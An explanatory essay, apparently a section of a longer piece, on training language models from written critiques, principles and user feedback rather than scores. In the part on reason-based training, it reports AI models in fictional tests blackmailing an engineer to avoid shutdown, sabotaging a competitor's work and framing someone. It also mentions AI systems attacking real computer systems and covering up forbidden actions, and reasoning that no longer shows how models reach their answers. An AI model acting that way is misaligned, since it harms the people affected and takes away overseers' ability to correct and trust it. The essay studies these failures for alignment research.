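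Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compared two ways of training a model with written critiques to training on rewards alone. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers a question, a much larger model writes a critique, and the small model tries again. Users want a good answer the first time, so the aim is to improve first attempts made without a critique. One method trains the model to make its first attempts more like its successful revisions, and the other trains it to predict the critique of its own answer.

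| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Stories, scored out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were largest where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The critiques helped little on their own. When the model was simply shown them during training and rewarded for both attempts, its first attempts at the logic puzzles reached only 35.2%.

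To test whether the words mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only that the answer was correct or incorrect. Learning from revisions then worked much worse. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques helped, but it doesn't show that the prose format did, because the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner and its critiques could contain knowledge the learner lacked. A human overseer's critique would help in the same way only if the overseer could see what had gone wrong.

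*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes dropping scores. Its method trains a model to produce answers that fit a given piece of written feedback, first on stored examples and then on new ones. This is meant to let a model that has seen many mixed comments combine them in new ways, as image generators do with captions.

### When a comparison misses what the user asked for

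A judge that only compares two answers may not detect that one of them did what the user asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Revisions made without the feedback fixed the problem less often, but in most settings a judge model preferred them. When the feedback came from real conversations, the judge preferred them whether a large or a small model wrote the revisions. When the feedback was artificial, the judge preferred the revisions made with feedback only if the small model wrote them.

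If the feedback had been useless, a fair judge should have been indifferent. The users may have known something about their needs that the judge couldn't detect, or a model told to fix one fault may make the rest of the answer worse. Either way, a developer who evaluated written feedback only by pairwise comparison could conclude that it does harm, even though it helps the model fix more of the problems that users raise.

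### The effort of stating a preference

Prose can also be less tiring than a long series of choices. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while it fetched things in a kitchen. Each participant watched videos and used three formats to state preferences about the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them.

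| Format | What happened |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Finished in 4 minutes 10 seconds on average |
| Free speech or text | Finished in 6 minutes 16 seconds on average |
| Pairwise comparisons | About 41 of 153 done when the 30-minute limit ran out |

Free language scored better than comparisons on every measure of workload. It took longer than the questionnaire, but people found it less mentally and physically demanding. Its average effort and frustration scores were slightly higher than the questionnaire's, which the researchers attributed to one person who had just done the comparisons.

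The study put pairwise comparison at a disadvantage by asking participants about every possible pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even a program that chose the most informative pairs would ask too much of these users, but they didn't test one. The study had ten participants, and it is better evidence against comparing every pair than against restricted formats in general, since the quickest format was a restricted one.

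Their paper also illustrates why prose can save so many questions. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a slow one, and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. They can say this in one sentence, whereas with comparisons they would have to judge several combinations before the pattern appeared. A model that adds a score for speed to a score for silence could not represent this preference at all.

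### Written principles for language models

A developer can write a general principle once and have a model apply it to every answer. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human judgments about harmful answers with a short list of principles in plain English, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model wrote an answer, criticised it against a principle from the list, and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used those choices for training, as in RLHF.

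Fernandes and colleagues report that the method made a model less harmful without making it less helpful. But the second stage still turned the prose into comparisons. A principle stating that a missed emergency is far worse than a long answer would affect which answer the judge picked, but each choice would not record how much worse, just as a human labeller's click does not.

More recent work trains models on the reasons behind a principle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehavior by Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's work or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

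The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a dilemma much like those in the tests and doesn't take the unethical option. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated answers to such dilemmas with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts still declined the unethical option but also explained its ethical reasons, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

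In a third dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical problem and asks for advice, and the AI gives a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. About 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit, where training on near-copies hadn't reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that training on near-copies is risky, because the tests stop revealing the problem while much of it remains.

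They also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Anthropic has described a related method, *Model Spec Midtraining*, which teaches a model its written specification so that later alignment training generalises better.

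The results are similar to those with the mushrooms. A transcript of an AI declining to blackmail someone is like an instruction, and many rules would fit it, including "don't blackmail people in stories like this one". A reason is like a description, because it covers cases that aren't in the transcript.

The experiments don't show that the reasons alone caused the difference, though. Repeating some of them with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain it. But the extra instructions also changed the tone of the answers and how much the AI deferred to people. All the models came from one company, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

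Anthropic's later assessment was less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Both accounts can be true, because reasons and documents can generalise much better than narrow examples without generalising to every situation a model meets.

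### Combining what many people write

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, could propose principles in their own words. To combine the proposals, the organisers had participants vote *agree*, *disagree* or *pass* on one another's statements, then built the constitution from those with broad support.

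Participants therefore proposed ideas in free language and voted on them in a very narrow format. This keeps much of the benefit of prose, because a participant can raise an idea that the organisers never considered. But as with comparisons, a vote doesn't show how much the voter cares, so the losses measured by distortion can return. A pass may mean that the voter is indifferent, undecided or confused by the wording.

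Votes on separate statements can also produce a set of principles that nobody could follow all at once. Suppose an answer about heartburn can meet any two of the following requirements but not all three.

| Statement | Ada | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every serious cause | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Give a sourced dose for each remedy | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Stay under 60 words | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

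Each overseer has asked for something possible, but every statement passes by two votes to one, and the resulting constitution is impossible to satisfy. The model applying it has to choose which principle to set aside, and the votes provide no guidance on that choice.

A language model could replace the ballot by reading everyone's paragraphs, including their reasons and priorities, and writing a summary. The model would then determine how much weight each person's reasons receive. A participant who wanted to check a summary of 1,000 paragraphs would have to read them all, which is more work than recounting votes.

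### Whose reading counts

Training on a written principle means training on a judge model's interpretation of it. Judge models disagreed about the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, even though each criterion usually concerned one feature of one answer. A principle such as "Put emergencies first" leaves more room for disagreement, because the judge also has to decide what counts as an emergency.

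The advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues gives some idea of how much interpretation can matter. Claude drafted each answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit more closely. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step, even though the same model applied the same constitution in both cases.

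An automatic check on the result may not test whether the system interpreted the person's words correctly. Shankar and colleagues convert a comment such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into decision trees, which a robot can follow exactly. A language model first classifies the problem as physical or psychological, using a framework from occupational therapy, and then writes rules about when to slow down. Because the model's output varies, the system repeats the process ten times and a second model chooses the best set of trees.

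The second model scores only the structure of the trees, such as whether each question tests one thing and whether every path ends in a valid setting. It is instructed to ignore the clinical logic. If one set of trees slows the robot only when it approaches the user and another slows it everywhere, both can get full marks, and the system then takes whichever came first. Occupational therapists validated the final rules, confirming that they were safe and matched what the users wanted, but a user at home wouldn't have a panel of therapists to do this.

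Overseers could ask a model how it interprets a principle, but its explanation may not match what it does. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?". Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

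The overseer could have the prose translated into a formal specification and approve that, but the specification can express only what its format allows, and a wrong formula is hard to spot. If the wish stays in prose, it is harder to see how likely an emergency must be before the assistant warns about it. The penalty in the reward function set that threshold exactly, whereas "far worse" fits many thresholds. A judge model that applies the phrase will in effect use one of them, and replacing the judge with a newer model could change the threshold even if the wording stays the same.
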